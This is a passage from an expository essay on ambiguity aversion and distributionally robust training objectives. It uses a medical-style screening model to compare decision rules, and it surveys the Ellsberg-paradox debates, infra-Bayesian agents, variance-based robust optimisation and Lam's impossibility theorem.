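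Barillas, Hansen and Sargent (2009), in *Doubts or Variability?*, reinterpreted the risk aversion coefficient as a measure of doubt about the model of economic growth. The two interpretations give equivalent formulas, so share prices cannot be used to distinguish them. Barillas and colleagues therefore judged the coefficient by how easily a statistician could tell the feared model from the reference model, rather than by how people behave in gambles. With 235 quarters of data, a coefficient of 34 corresponds to a detection error probability of 10%, a coefficient of 44 to 5%, and the full 50 to about 3%. Moderate doubt can therefore replace most of the implausible risk aversion, but some remains unexplained if the detection error probability must be at least 10%.

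The two interpretations imply different effects of more data on the coefficient. If people keep the detection error at 10%, four times as many quarters of data would reduce the coefficient from 34 to about 18. If the coefficient reflects a real aversion to risk, it would stay at 34.

Developers can apply the same test to a training objective. In the screening example, a detection error of about a quarter gives a θ of 500 with 1,000 labels, and a θ of about 1,300 with 10,000. The effective cost of a missed danger falls from 858 to about 610, and it would approach 500 with still more labels. Kuhn and colleagues describe the general version, in which the ambiguity set shrinks towards a single distribution as data accumulate and DRO turns into ordinary expected-cost minimisation. If a developer would keep the cost at 858 however good the evidence became, then the reason for it can't be doubt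 about the rate. (If the doubt concerns other hospitals, good evidence means labels from those hospitals.)

An operator who doubts the rate and one who has raised the cost also differ in their answers to several other questions. In the answers below, the first has a θ of 250 and the second has a cost of 1,594, and both refer cases when the estimated rate is 0.1%.

| Change to the situation | Operator who doubts the rate | Operator who raised the cost |
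|---|---|---|
| The rate is known to be exactly 0.1% | Approves | Refers |
| The operator can approve a random third of cases | Approves a third | Refers every case |
| A trustworthy audit would establish whether the rate is 0.1% | Would pay for it if confident of the answer | Sees no benefit if confident of the answer |

The same difference can appear within one data set. Suppose two kinds of case both have an estimated danger rate of 0.14%, one based on 1,000 labels and the other on 10,000. With the values of θ above, the break-even rates are about 0.117% and 0.164%, so an operator who doubts the rates refers the first kind and approves the second. A single cost table, or a single θ, gives the same decision for both kinds. To make the objective reflect doubt, a developer therefore has to vary θ with the evidence for each kind of case.

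## Whether ambiguity aversion is rational

Doubt about an error rate doesn't by itself justify pessimism, because a developer can doubt an estimate and still use it. Ellsberg's urns provide the usual justification, in four steps:

1. Many people prefer known odds to unknown ones.
2. They keep this preference after someone shows them that it conflicts with Savage's axioms.
3. They have it because the evidence about the unknown odds is weak.
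4. A theory of rational choice should accommodate preferences that survive reflection and respond to the quality of the evidence.

Most arguments for ambiguity aversion support the claim that rationality permits pessimism, but not the stronger claim that rationality requires it. They support the view that a developer can rationally train against an unfavourable error rate, but they don't show that a developer who minimises expected loss is making a mistake.

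The first step holds for moderately likely gains but is less well supported for unlikely losses, where experimenters found only slight ambiguity aversion on average and wide differences between people.

### Reflection, suspicion and weak evidence

The best-known attack on the second and third steps comes from Al-Najjar and Weinstein in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (2008), a draft of the paper they published a year later as *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*. They borrow Gilboa and Schmeidler's test of rationality, under which a choice is rational if the person doesn't regret it after hearing it analysed, without learning any new facts. People who judge an event less likely than one of its sub-events fail this test, because they typically feel embarrassed once someone explains the mistake. Al-Najjar and Weinstein think people who make Ellsberg's choices would feel the same if they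 saw what those choices imply for a series of decisions.

They also offer a different explanation of the choices. Outside the laboratory, a person who offers a bet often knows more about the odds, or can change them, so it is wise to be wary. Experimental subjects may carry this habit over to an urn that nobody can tamper with. Nate Soares (So8res on LessWrong) gives the example of a bookmaker who offers even odds on one player in a tennis match known to be lopsided. The offer is evidence that this player is the weaker one, so someone who maximises expected utility would also refuse it. Soares attributes much of the remaining aversion to dislike of risk and of losses, and concludes that ambiguity aversion is possible for a rational agent but a bias in humans.

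Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, finds it hard to believe that so many subjects, of different ages and in different countries, are misapplying a habit. Even if they are, the habit suits some uses of a model. Fraudsters who study a screening model will send it the cases it tends to approve, so the share of approved cases that are dangerous will rise after deployment. A developer who expects this can justify assuming a higher rate by ordinary expected-cost reasoning alone. This reason for pessimism doesn't apply to screening for tumours, because tumours don't respond to the model.

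*Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?* (Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler, 2009) defends the third and fourth steps more directly. Savage's axioms require only that a person's choices fit together. Someone who starts out certain that smoking is harmless can satisfy all of them and never learn otherwise. Gilboa and colleagues therefore add a second standard, that evidence or reasoning should justify a person's beliefs. They imagine hearing of a talk on "cydophines" and "abordites", two invented words, and having to state the probability that all cydophines are abordites. Any answer would be consistent with the axioms, but no evidence or reasoning would support it.

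When the two standards conflict, they see two options. A person can fall back on a default, as doctors do with common practice, or plan for the worst case. Relying on a default can bias the person towards the status quo, and planning for the worst case violates the sure-thing principle, so there may be no perfectly rational choice. This is an argument that ambiguity aversion is permissible. It is weaker for the screening operator than for someone asked about cydophines, because the operator's 1,000 labelled cases give the estimate of 0.1% some justification.

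### Sunk costs and unwanted information

Al-Najjar and Weinstein's main examples add a second decision to Ellsberg's three-colour urn. Before the draw, a player can pay a fee to receive $100 if the ball is yellow. The player then hears whether it is yellow and, if it isn't, bets on red or black for $100.

Suppose the player ranks plans by their lowest expected payoff and always carries out the chosen plan. Betting on red without paying the fee guarantees an expected $33. Paying the fee and betting on black guarantees an expected $67 minus the fee, because black and yellow balls always make up 60 of the 90. With a fee of $30, the player pays and later bets on black. With a fee of $40, the player doesn't pay and later bets on red. But by the time of the bet, the player faces the same situation in both cases, with a ball that is either red or black and a $100 prize for either colour, so the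 choice of colour depends on a sunk cost.

A player who reconsiders instead of keeping to the plan faces another problem. The natural method is to update every distribution in the ambiguity set by Bayes' rule. Once the player learns that the ball isn't yellow, the probability of red changes from exactly 1/3 to anything from 1/3 to 1, and the probability of black could be anything from 0 to 2/3. Red now has the better worst case, so a player who meant to bet on black switches. Switching can leave the player worse off whatever happens. For example, a player might turn down a free bet on "red or yellow" and pay $1 to keep both options open, planning to end up with "black or yellow". If the ball is yellow, both bets win, and if it isn't, the player switches to red. Either way, the player gets the same result as the free bet, minus $1.

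A player who foresees the switch would rather not hear the news. An example with a fair coin makes this starker. A bet pays $100 on heads and costs $40. Someone also draws a card from a deck of unknown composition, in which the proportion of red cards, q, could be anything from 0 to 1. An honest observer then reports a "match" if the coin shows heads and the card is red, or if the coin shows tails and the card is black. By Bayes' rule,

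probability of heads after a match = ½q / (½q + ½(1 − q)) = q

probability of heads after no match = ½(1 − q) / (½(1 − q) + ½q) = 1 − q

The probability of heads is exactly one half before the report but could be anything from 0 to 1 after either report, which statisticians call dilation. For a player who uses maxmin, the bet's value falls from $50 to nothing, so this player would pay up to $10 not to hear a free report. For any single value of q, the probabilities of heads after the two possible reports average out to one half. The bet loses its value because the player fears a different q after each report, 0 after a match and 1 after no match.

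### Two out of three

Siniscalchi replies that anyone who allows Ellsberg's choices has to give something up, and that Al-Najjar and Weinstein's examples only illustrate what is lost. Expected utility has two convenient properties: consequentialism, which means a choice depends only on what can still happen, and dynamic consistency, which means people carry out the plan they judged best at the start. A theory that allows every attitude to ambiguity cannot keep both in full.

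Siniscalchi prefers to give up dynamic consistency. On this view, a person who refuses information gives up its benefits for the sake of commitment. Suppose a player must choose in advance between betting on "red or yellow", which guarantees $33, and betting on black alone, which guarantees nothing. If the player can first learn whether the ball is yellow, and can commit to a plan, then claiming yellow when it comes up and betting on black otherwise guarantees $67. Without commitment, the player will switch to red on learning that the ball is not yellow, which brings the guarantee back to $33.

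Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that ambiguity-averse people create this need for commitment themselves. They argue that a smoker who throws away cigarettes is fighting a craving that reasoning can't remove, whereas a decision-maker can change a way of modelling uncertainty that leads to inconsistent choices. Siniscalchi answers that theorists should study preferences people have already reconsidered, and that inconsistency over time isn't enough to call those preferences irrational. This defends people who keep such preferences, but a developer choosing a training method has no settled preference to respect and can choose a method that avoids the inconsistency.

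Hanany and Klibanoff give up consequentialism instead. When news would make their decision-maker reverse an earlier plan, the decision-maker discards the distributions that cause the reversal. In the sunk-cost example, a player who has paid $30 discards every urn with fewer than 15 black balls, which is just enough to make black as good a bet as red. Siniscalchi objects to this too, because ambiguity is supposed to depend on the available information. In a similar example, the same news leaves a person with no ambiguity if yellow would have paid a prize, but with a range of probabilities if it wouldn't have.

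Epstein and Schneider keep both properties by requiring the ambiguity set to satisfy a condition called rectangularity. If the probabilities of the possible reports are taken from one distribution in the set, and the probabilities that apply after each report from any others, the combined distribution must also belong to the set. The coin example fails this condition because combining q = 0 after a match with q = 1 after no match gives heads a probability of zero, although everyone knows that the coin is fair. A player could satisfy the condition by adding that distribution to the set, but would then value a bet on a fair coin at nothing from the start. Al-Najjar and Weinstein find a similar failure in the urn, where the condition would require a distribution that gives red a probability of 1/9. They object that a theory of rational choice shouldn't exclude ordinary kinds of news just because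 it handles them badly.

In *Rejoinder*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) ended the exchange with a partial concession. They credit Bewley, Gilboa and Schmeidler with exposing weaknesses in the foundations of economics, since Bayesian methods don't explain what makes a belief reasonable or how people should form one.

### Raiffa's coin

Howard Raiffa answered Ellsberg in 1961 with an argument that uses only a fair coin and no new information. Players usually prefer red to black, and "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". Raiffa compared two plans that let the coin choose the bet.

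| | Chance of winning if red | If black | If yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads: bet on red. Tails: bet on black or yellow | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Heads: bet on black. Tails: bet on red or yellow | ½ | ½ | ½ |

The first plan should be better because it gives the player the preferred bet however the coin lands, yet both plans offer the same chances whatever colour comes up.

A player who uses maxmin can avoid Raiffa's objection by averaging over the coin before finding the worst case, as in Gilboa and Schmeidler's framework. Both plans are then worth ½, whereas finding the worst case of each bet first makes the first plan worth ½ and the second 1/6. A player who averages first is indifferent between the plans, and so must deny that a plan that is better for each result of the coin is always better overall. This means rejecting the independence axiom, which ambiguity-averse people already do. Raiffa's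 example makes the rejection seem harder to accept, but people who were comfortable with it before may remain so.

Soares describes a man, Sir Percy, who believes that a coin's probability of heads is between 0.4 and 0.6. One bet wins him 60 cents on heads and loses him 50 cents on tails, and another does the reverse. He judges bets by their worst-case expected value, which is −6 cents for each of these, so he refuses either one offered alone. He accepts the two together, because the pair pays 10 cents for certain. Someone who maximises expected utility would accept at least one of the bets, whatever single probability they assigned to heads. Sir Percy's decisions therefore depend on whether he evaluates the bets separately or together, and a developer has to settle the same question for a model's decisions.

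### Robustness as an alternative

Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, agrees with Al-Najjar and Weinstein that economists have not shown Ellsberg's choices to be rational responses to weak evidence. But he argues that weak evidence does require departing from expected utility. He thinks the right response is robustness, which means avoiding arbitrary and one-sided choices and does not involve a dislike of ambiguity.

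Nehring starts from a set of reasonable probability distributions and calls one option better than another only if its expected utility is at least as high under every distribution in the set. Otherwise the person suspends judgement. With this rule, updating every distribution by Bayes' rule causes none of the reversals above. If the rate of dangerous cases lies between 0.05% and 0.5%, approval is better at one end of that range and referral at the other, so the operator suspends judgement between the two options.

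Nehring argues against simply picking one reasonable distribution and acting on it, using a version of Pascal's wager with many jealous gods. A secular life is worth −10 if some god exists and 0 if none does. Following a faith is worth 9 if its own god exists, −11 if another does and −1 if none does. A faith is therefore worth choosing only if its god has a probability above 5%. But the evidence is the same for every god, and with more than 20 faiths, the gods can't all have a probability above 5%. A person who settles on one faith is acting on a probability that nothing supports. Choosing a faith at random is no better, because with that many faiths its expected value is below that of a secular life whether or not a god exists.

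This is a good argument against choosing a distribution by whim, but it gives less guidance when the options aren't symmetrical. Nehring's own rule scores each option under every extreme distribution in the set, by how far it gets from the worst available expected utility to the best. It then picks the option whose lowest score is highest. When a person can't compare two options, the rule always prescribes a coin toss, so the screening operator would approve a random half of the cases, whether the top of the range were 0.21% or 50%. Nehring admits that ignoring the stakes may seem counterintuitive and that the rule is probably too simple. A developer who has carefully specified how bad each error is has particular reason to reject a rule that hardly uses that information.

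Nehring also finds a limited role for maxmin. Robust choices can depend on which other options are available, much as the choice of a faith did. If a person insists that their choices shouldn't depend on this, a version of maxmin follows from Nehring's other conditions, with the reasonable distributions as the ambiguity set. Nehring calls this response "semi-rational".

### Infra-Bayesian agents

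In 2020, the AI safety researchers Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning built around maxmin. It describes agents in a world too complex for any of their hypotheses to be exactly right. Such an agent assigns probabilities to some possibilities, groups others in a set without assigning them probabilities, and chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected value.

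Its update rule preserves the original plan. As Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, set it out, each member of the agent's set has a probability distribution μ, a scale λ and an offset b, and scores a policy by

λ × expected return under μ + b

When the agent observes something, it keeps the part of μ that fits the observation, adds to b the expected return from the possibilities the observation rules out, and then rescales the whole set.

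This removes the reversal in Ellsberg's urn. Suppose yellow would have paid $100 and the ball turns out not to be yellow. The agent still counts $100 times the original probability of yellow. A bet on black therefore scores $67 for every mixture, while a bet on red can score as little as $33, so the agent bets on black. If yellow would have paid nothing, the agent adds nothing and bets on red. Both choices match its original plan. However, the agent's choice between red and black depends on a prize it can no longer win, which is what Al-Najjar and Weinstein complained of. In Siniscalchi's terms, infra-Bayesianism gives up consequentialism.

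Aryal and colleagues built a small working agent and tested it on bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between "arms" with uncertain rewards. In one problem, an unknown and possibly hostile mechanism resets the chance of a reward at every step, between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The agent always chooses the second arm, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. Even if the first arm keeps yielding more, the agent ignores this by design, because the mechanism might be luring it into a worse choice. This caution is sensible against a real opponent but otherwise wastes reward. The example also doesn't require maxmin, since a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior over the permitted range would choose the second arm too, as Aryal and colleagues acknowledge.

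In a second problem, the agent can learn. One arm pays off 70% of the time and the other 30%, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a "risky" world, the better-paying arm also carries a small chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent doesn't assign a probability to the world being risky. The table compares this agent with Bayesian agents that always choose the arm with the highest expected reward. Regret is the expected reward an agent loses compared with the best policy for the true world.

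| Risky worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent does far better than a Bayesian agent that is badly wrong about the world, but no better than one that is right. In mostly safe worlds, its median regret is about a hundred times higher than the Bayesian agent's. Each choice of the worse arm adds 0.4 to regret, so a regret of 39.6 means the agent chose that arm 99 times.

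A less extreme Bayesian might have avoided most of the damage. The reported regrets imply a 1% chance of catastrophe each time an agent chooses the trapped arm in a risky world, or an expected loss of about 10. A Bayesian agent that could tell the arms apart would avoid the higher-reward arm if it thought the risky world was more than about 4% likely. If the objective already includes the loss from a disaster, a modest probability of disaster can make a Bayesian agent as cautious as a maxmin agent.

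### Training once, retraining and buying labels

The objections about changing plans mostly don't apply to a single training run, because the trained model is a complete plan that fixes in advance what to do with every input, and the developer evaluates it as a whole. The reversals return if someone recalculates the worst case after some of the information has arrived.

Suppose there is enough data to know that 0.15% of cases are dangerous. Approval then has an expected loss of 0.75 per case, which is better than the loss of 1 from referral. New software now flags half of the cases, but nobody knows how the flag relates to danger. The rate of dangerous cases could be anywhere from 0 to 0.3% in either group. If the operator assumes the worst case for each group separately, approval has an expected loss of 1.5 in both, so the operator refers everything. The flag has therefore made every decision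 worse, as the observer's report did in the coin example.

Training on both groups together avoids this if the ambiguity set is constrained so that the two rates average 0.15%. Only one group can then be at 0.3%, so approving everything still has a worst-case cost of 0.75. If the developer instead lets each group's rate vary independently, the set includes an impossible case in which both are at 0.3%, and the trained model refers everything. So the developer needs to keep what is known about the overall rate when the group rates are uncertain.

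Buying more labels is a sequential decision that a single training run can't settle. Suppose an operator applies maxmin to rates of dangerous cases from 0.05% to 0.5%, and therefore refers every case. Someone then offers 10,000 new labels. The operator could plan to approve cases if at most 11 of the labels are dangerous, which would keep the top of a 95% interval below the break-even rate of 0.2%. If the true rate is 0.1%, this plan reduces the expected cost per case from 1 to about 0.65. If the true rate is 0.22%, there is a small chance that a misleadingly good sample leads the operator to approve, which raises the expected cost above that of referral by less than 0.001. Even this small increase makes the plan's worst case worse than referral's, so the operator won't pay anything for the labels.

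If the labels arrive anyway and only ten are "dangerous", an operator who resets the range to the new interval will approve, even though the earlier calculation rejected this plan. The operator can avoid this conflict by choosing the labelling budget with a rule that gives weight to what the labels could save, such as expected cost or minimax regret (which compares each plan with the best choice for each possible rate). Maxmin is a poor guide to how much evidence to collect, even for a developer who has good reasons to use it in training.

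### Do many decisions average out?

A deployed model makes so many decisions that good and bad luck cancel, which is a common defence of using expected cost. But an error in the estimated rate does not cancel, because it affects every decision in the same direction. The table shows the standard deviation of the average cost per approval, first from luck alone, with the rate known to be 0.1%, and then from doubt about the rate alone. For the doubt, it uses the earlier operator's probabilities of 8/9 for a rate of 0.05% and 1/9 for a rate of 0.5%.

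| Number of approvals | Spread from luck | Spread from doubt about the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 100,000 | 0.05 | 0.71 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.005 | 0.71 |

As the model handles more cases, luck soon becomes negligible, but the doubt about the rate stays the same. Gilboa and colleagues give an example with the same structure, in which a public health official must decide whether to give all newborns a vaccine that will prevent some deaths and cause others, at unknown rates. With so many newborns, some deaths are almost certain either way, but the official is no closer to knowing which policy will cause fewer.

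Expected cost may still be the right objective even though the averaging argument fails. An operator who trusts the weights can still average the two rates and approve, and any dislike of large totals belongs in the cost table. The shared error supports pessimism about the rate only if the operator has no weights to trust.

Errors can also average out across models. If an organisation runs 200 screening models, each with its own labels and unrelated errors in its estimated rate, doubt about the rates produces a spread of about 0.05 in the models' average cost, compared with 0.71 for a single model. The organisation then has less reason to make each model pessimistic, unless the same labelling team has missed the same kind of danger in all 200 data sets.

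## Error rates estimated from a finite sample

The error rate that the screening operator estimates from the 1,000 labelled cases could be wrong because there are too few cases or because they differ from future ones. Suppose for now that they are a fair sample, so their number is the only problem. The operator could then determine the rate by labelling more cases, and could meanwhile use one of several statistical methods to decide how far to distrust the estimate.

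### Ambiguity sets from confidence regions

A 95% confidence region is a set of distributions, calculated by a procedure that captures the true distribution in at least 95% of samples. A developer can use such a region as the ambiguity set. Whenever it contains the true distribution, no decision has a true expected cost above its worst-case expected cost. So, with a probability of at least 95%,

true expected cost of the chosen decision ≤ its worst-case expected cost

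This holds even if the developer chooses the decision after seeing the data, because the region covers every decision at once.

In the screening example, only the upper end of the range of rates matters, so the operator needs a one-sided bound. This is the highest rate at which 5% of samples would contain as few dangerous cases as the experts found. For one dangerous case in 1,000, the bound is 0.47%, because at that rate the chance of finding none is 0.9% and the chance of finding exactly one is 4.1%. Approval then has a worst-case cost of 2.37, so the operator refers. If the experts had found 100 dangerous cases among 100,000, the estimate would still be 0.1%, but the bound would be 0.12%. The worst-case cost would be 0.59, and the operator would approve.

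The more kinds of case a model distinguishes, the more pessimistic each bound must be for all of them to hold together. Suppose there are 100 kinds, each with 1,000 labels. If each kind has a 95% bound, on average up to five of the bounds will be too low. A developer who wants 95% confidence that all 100 hold can give each kind a 99.95% bound. For a kind with one dangerous case among its 1,000 labels, that bound is 1.0%, and approval has a worst-case loss of 5.

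### The variance expansion

A single error rate can't summarise the losses of most models, so Duchi and Namkoong (2016) let an opponent reweight the whole training set in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*. The chi-square divergence of the opponent's weights from equal weights can be at most ρ/n, where n is the number of examples and the developer chooses ρ.

The worst case has a simple formula. Each example starts with a weight of 1/n, and the opponent changes it to 1/n + uᵢ. The changes must sum to zero, and the limit on the divergence is

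(1/2n) × Σ (n uᵢ)² ≤ ρ/n, which is the same as Σ uᵢ² ≤ 2ρ/n²

Call the losses zᵢ, their mean z̄ and their variance s². Because the changes sum to zero, the reweighted loss is

z̄ + Σ uᵢ (zᵢ − z̄)

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum can't exceed the square root of Σ uᵢ² times the square root of Σ (zᵢ − z̄)². The first factor is at most √(2ρ)/n and the second is √(n s²). The opponent reaches this limit by making each uᵢ proportional to zᵢ − z̄, which gives

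worst-case loss = sample mean + √(2ρ × sample variance / n)

The formula is exact as long as no weight has to become negative. Otherwise, the formula overestimates the worst case by at most 2ρ/n times the range of the losses.

The square root of the variance divided by n is the standard error of the mean, so the developer adds √(2ρ) standard errors to the average loss. When ρ is about 1.35, this adds 1.645 standard errors, as in a one-sided 95% bound. Maurer and Pontil had already proposed penalising the variance directly, but that objective can have many local minima. The worst-case version is convex whenever the loss is convex, so standard methods can find its minimum.

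In the screening example, the standard error of the cost of approval is 0.50, so the formula gives 0.5 + 1.645 × 0.50, or about 1.32. The opponent produces this increase by raising the weight on the one dangerous case from 0.1% to 0.26%. The table compares this method with the binomial bound at the same 95% level.

| Dangerous cases found | Binomial bound on the rate | Worst-case cost of approval, binomial | Worst-case cost of approval, reweighting |
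|---|---|---|---|
| 0 in 1,000 | 0.30% | 1.50 | 0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.47% | 2.37 | 1.32 |
| 10 in 10,000 | 0.17% | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| 100 in 100,000 | 0.12% | 0.59 | 0.58 |

The methods agree closely once the sample contains 100 dangerous cases. With only one, reweighting gives too low a bound on the expected loss from approval, because the normal approximation it relies on is poor for such small counts. If the true rate were 0.3%, about 20% of samples of 1,000 would contain at most one dangerous case. The bound would then be 1.32 or less, when the true expected loss is 1.5. It would therefore fail about 20% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

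At the 95% level, the operator with one dangerous case in 1,000 refers under both methods. At the 80% level, the operator refers under the binomial method, which gives a loss of 1.50, but approves under reweighting, which gives 0.92.

### Errors that the sample does not contain

Like relative entropy, reweighting cannot account for dangerous cases when the sample contains none. The worst-case loss it calculates for approval is zero after 1,000 clean labels, and would also be zero after ten.

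The binomial bound depends on the number of clean labels. For 1,000 clean labels the bound is 0.30%, the rate at which a sample of that size would be clean 5% of the time. This gives approval a worst-case cost of 1.50, so the operator refers. The operator would approve only after about 1,500 labels with no dangerous cases.

Large neural networks can create the same problem even when the sample contains dangerous cases. If a network memorises the training labels, its training losses and their variance are close to zero, so the robust objective is almost the same as the ordinary one. The network's errors would show up on held-out examples, which the training objective doesn't include.

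### What the robust objective guarantees

Duchi and Namkoong prove two main guarantees for bounded losses. With high probability, every model's true expected loss is at most its worst-case loss plus a term proportional to ρ/n. The model that training selects also has a true expected loss no higher than

the minimum, over models, of (true expected loss + 2 × √(2ρ × true variance / n))

plus another term proportional to ρ/n. Suppose some model has both a low loss and a low variance. Its square-root term is small, so the selected model's excess loss shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n. The usual guarantee for ordinary training shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n, which is much slower.

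In one constructed example, the excess loss of ordinary training shrinks more slowly with the sample size n than that of robust training. The task is to estimate the median of data that take the values −1, 0 and 1. The two outer values are equally likely, and zero has a probability of 1/√n. The loss is |answer − value| − |value|. The correct answer is 0, but ordinary training gives 1 or −1 whenever more than half the sample has that value. For samples of at least 20, this happens with a probability of at least 8.8%, and the excess loss is then at least 1/√n. Robust training favours the correct answer because its loss is zero on every example and so has no variance. With a probability of at least 1 − 4/n, the excess loss of robust training is at most 45 × ln(n)/n.

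Duchi and Namkoong call the example specially constructed. Because the constant of 45 is large, the guaranteed loss for robust training falls below 1/√n only when n exceeds about 330,000, although robust training may do better than its guarantee.

The constants matter even more in the screening example. For a choice between two policies at 95% confidence, the first guarantee requires a ρ of about 51. With 1,000 labels and a largest cost of 500, its extra term is about 93, but the operator needs to know whether the cost of approval is above or below 1. The required ρ also grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. A network with a million parameters and 100,000 training examples would need a ρ in the millions, and the extra term would exceed the largest possible loss.

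### Tests on rare classes

Developers can ignore the theoretical value of ρ and try several values instead. Duchi and Namkoong did this with linear classifiers trained to predict whether an HIV-1 enzyme will cut a protein fragment. Their data set has 6,590 fragments, of which the enzyme cuts 1,360. In each of 50 trials, they trained the classifiers on a random nine tenths of the data and tested them on the rest.

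| | Ordinary training | Robust training, ρ = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Test error, all fragments | 6.39% | 5.67% |
| Test error, rare class (cut) | 18.79% | 14.65% |
| Test error, common class (not cut) | 3.17% | 3.32% |
| Average test loss | 0.171 | 0.303 |

Robust training reduced errors on the rare class by about four percentage points, with almost no increase in errors on the common class. Ordinary training fits the rare class badly, which makes the losses vary more, so an opponent who exploits variance puts more weight on that class. The average test loss rose even though the classifiers made fewer errors, and Duchi and Namkoong say they can't explain this.

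A second test used 804,414 Reuters news documents in four overlapping categories. Economics, the rarest, contained about 15% of the documents. Robust training with a ρ of 100,000 raised recall, the share of economics documents that the classifier finds, from 67.56% to 76.78%. Precision, the share of documents labeled as economics that belong in that category, fell from 89% to 86.56%. For every 1,000 economics documents, the classifier produced about 92 more correct labels and 36 more false ones. Raising ρ to a million added another 29 correct labels and about 150 false ones.

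Whether either change is worthwhile depends on how harmful a missed document is compared with a false label. A developer who has specified those harms could train on them directly, but Duchi and Namkoong compared robust training only with unweighted training and standard regularisers, so their results don't show that pessimism improves on training with correctly specified harms. The "rare" classes made up 15% and 21% of the data, so the training sets contained more than a thousand examples of each, whereas the screening operator has one example. The values of ρ were also thousands of times larger than the 1.35 that corresponds to 95% confidence for a single policy, so the experiments provide little evidence about using confidence regions to choose an ambiguity set.

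### Lam's impossibility theorem

Lam (2021), in *On the Impossibility of Statistically Improving Empirical Optimization*, proved that robust training generally cannot improve on empirical optimization in large samples, even though the approximations behind robust training become accurate there. The theorem concerns the shortfall, which is the true expected cost of the trained decision minus that of the best possible decision. The shortfall is random because it depends on which sample the developer draws.

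Lam considers methods, including regularisation and DRO, with a setting λ that gives ordinary training when it is zero. For smooth problems with a fixed number of parameters, no choice of λ that shrinks to zero as data accumulate can improve the distribution of the shortfall in large samples. This means that whatever increasing convex function a developer applies to the shortfall, the function's average is at least as low under ordinary training, apart from differences that become negligible. Convex functions penalise large shortfalls heavily, so even a developer who mainly fears an unlucky sample gains nothing from pessimism.

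With one parameter, the shortfall near the best value is proportional to the square of the estimation error. Suppose ordinary training is off by +1 or −1 with equal probability, so the squared error is always 1. A method that shifts every estimate upwards by 0.5 is off by 1.5 or −0.5, with squared errors of 2.25 and 0.25. The average squared error rises to 1.25, and the results vary more. Shifting downwards has the same effect, because the developer can't tell whether a given estimate is too high or too low.

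A shift much smaller than the sampling error makes no difference, while a much larger one increases the shortfall and accounts for most of it. With ρ fixed, Duchi and Namkoong's ambiguity set produces a shift about as large as the sampling error. In their large-sample analysis, which agrees with Lam's theorem, robust training leaves the variance of the estimate unchanged but adds a bias proportional to √ρ. The bias disappears in some problems, such as linear regression with normally distributed errors.

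Statisticians have long known that ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients, can beat ordinary least squares on average. Lam reconciles this with the theorem by noting that the improvement from the penalty is proportional to 1/n², while the shortfall is proportional to 1/n, so the improvement soon becomes negligible by comparison as the sample grows.

### Do rare errors and neural networks meet the assumptions?

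The theorem assumes that the examples are independent draws from the distribution the model will face, which is also the assumption of this section. Its other assumptions are more technical:

- **Smooth costs.** The true expected cost is twice differentiable near the best decision, with zero slope there and no downward curvature.
- **A nearly linear response.** Small changes in the data or in λ move the trained solution by a proportional amount, and the remainder is negligible.
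- **A shift that matters.** Changing λ moves the solution in a direction that affects the expected cost.
- **Vanishing pessimism.** λ shrinks to zero as the sample grows.
- **A fixed dimension.** The number of parameters stays the same while the number of examples becomes large.

Rare errors can meet these assumptions if there are enough of them. A model that gives each case a risk score and refers those above a threshold can have a smooth expected cost. With hundreds of dangerous cases near the threshold, a few more or fewer would move the threshold only slightly. But the operator with one dangerous case in 1,000 is choosing between approving and referring, and two more dangerous cases would abruptly reverse that choice.

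The theorem applies poorly to large neural networks, which often have more parameters than training examples. Many settings of those parameters may fit the data equally well, and the starting point and optimisation method determine which one training finds. There may therefore be no single best solution for the estimates to settle around, so the theorem gives no reason to expect pessimism to help or harm large networks.

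Lam lists other exceptions, including small samples, problems with many parameters but a simple underlying pattern, and losses with kinks, as in Duchi and Namkoong's median example. In some inventory problems with small samples, researchers have found methods that beat ordinary training for every value of the unknown parameter.

In the screening example with 1,000 labels, no rule is best at every rate. An operator who minimises average loss on the sample approves if the sample contains at most one dangerous case. An operator who uses an 80% binomial bound approves only if it contains none, and one who uses a 95% bound always refers. The table gives the average shortfall per future case.

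| True rate of danger | Ordinary training | 80% bound | 95% bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| 0.1% | 0.13 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| 0.3% | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 0.5% | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0 |

Using the bounds reduces the shortfall by at most about 0.10 per case when danger is common, and increases it by several times that amount when danger is rare. An operator would need fairly strong grounds for expecting a high rate before the 95% bound reduced the average shortfall.

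### Lower sensitivity or lower cost

Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization Is a Multi-Objective Problem*, accept that DRO may not reduce average cost on new data. They argue that it has a second aim, which is to make the expected cost less sensitive to errors in the probabilities. They define worst-case sensitivity as the rate at which the worst-case expected cost rises when the ambiguity set begins to grow. For a small set of size ε, DRO comes close to minimising

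expected cost + g(ε) × worst-case sensitivity

where g(ε) is √ε for smooth f-divergences such as relative entropy, and ε for the other sets they study. Developers can solve the problem for several values of ε, plot expected cost against sensitivity, and choose the trade-off they prefer.

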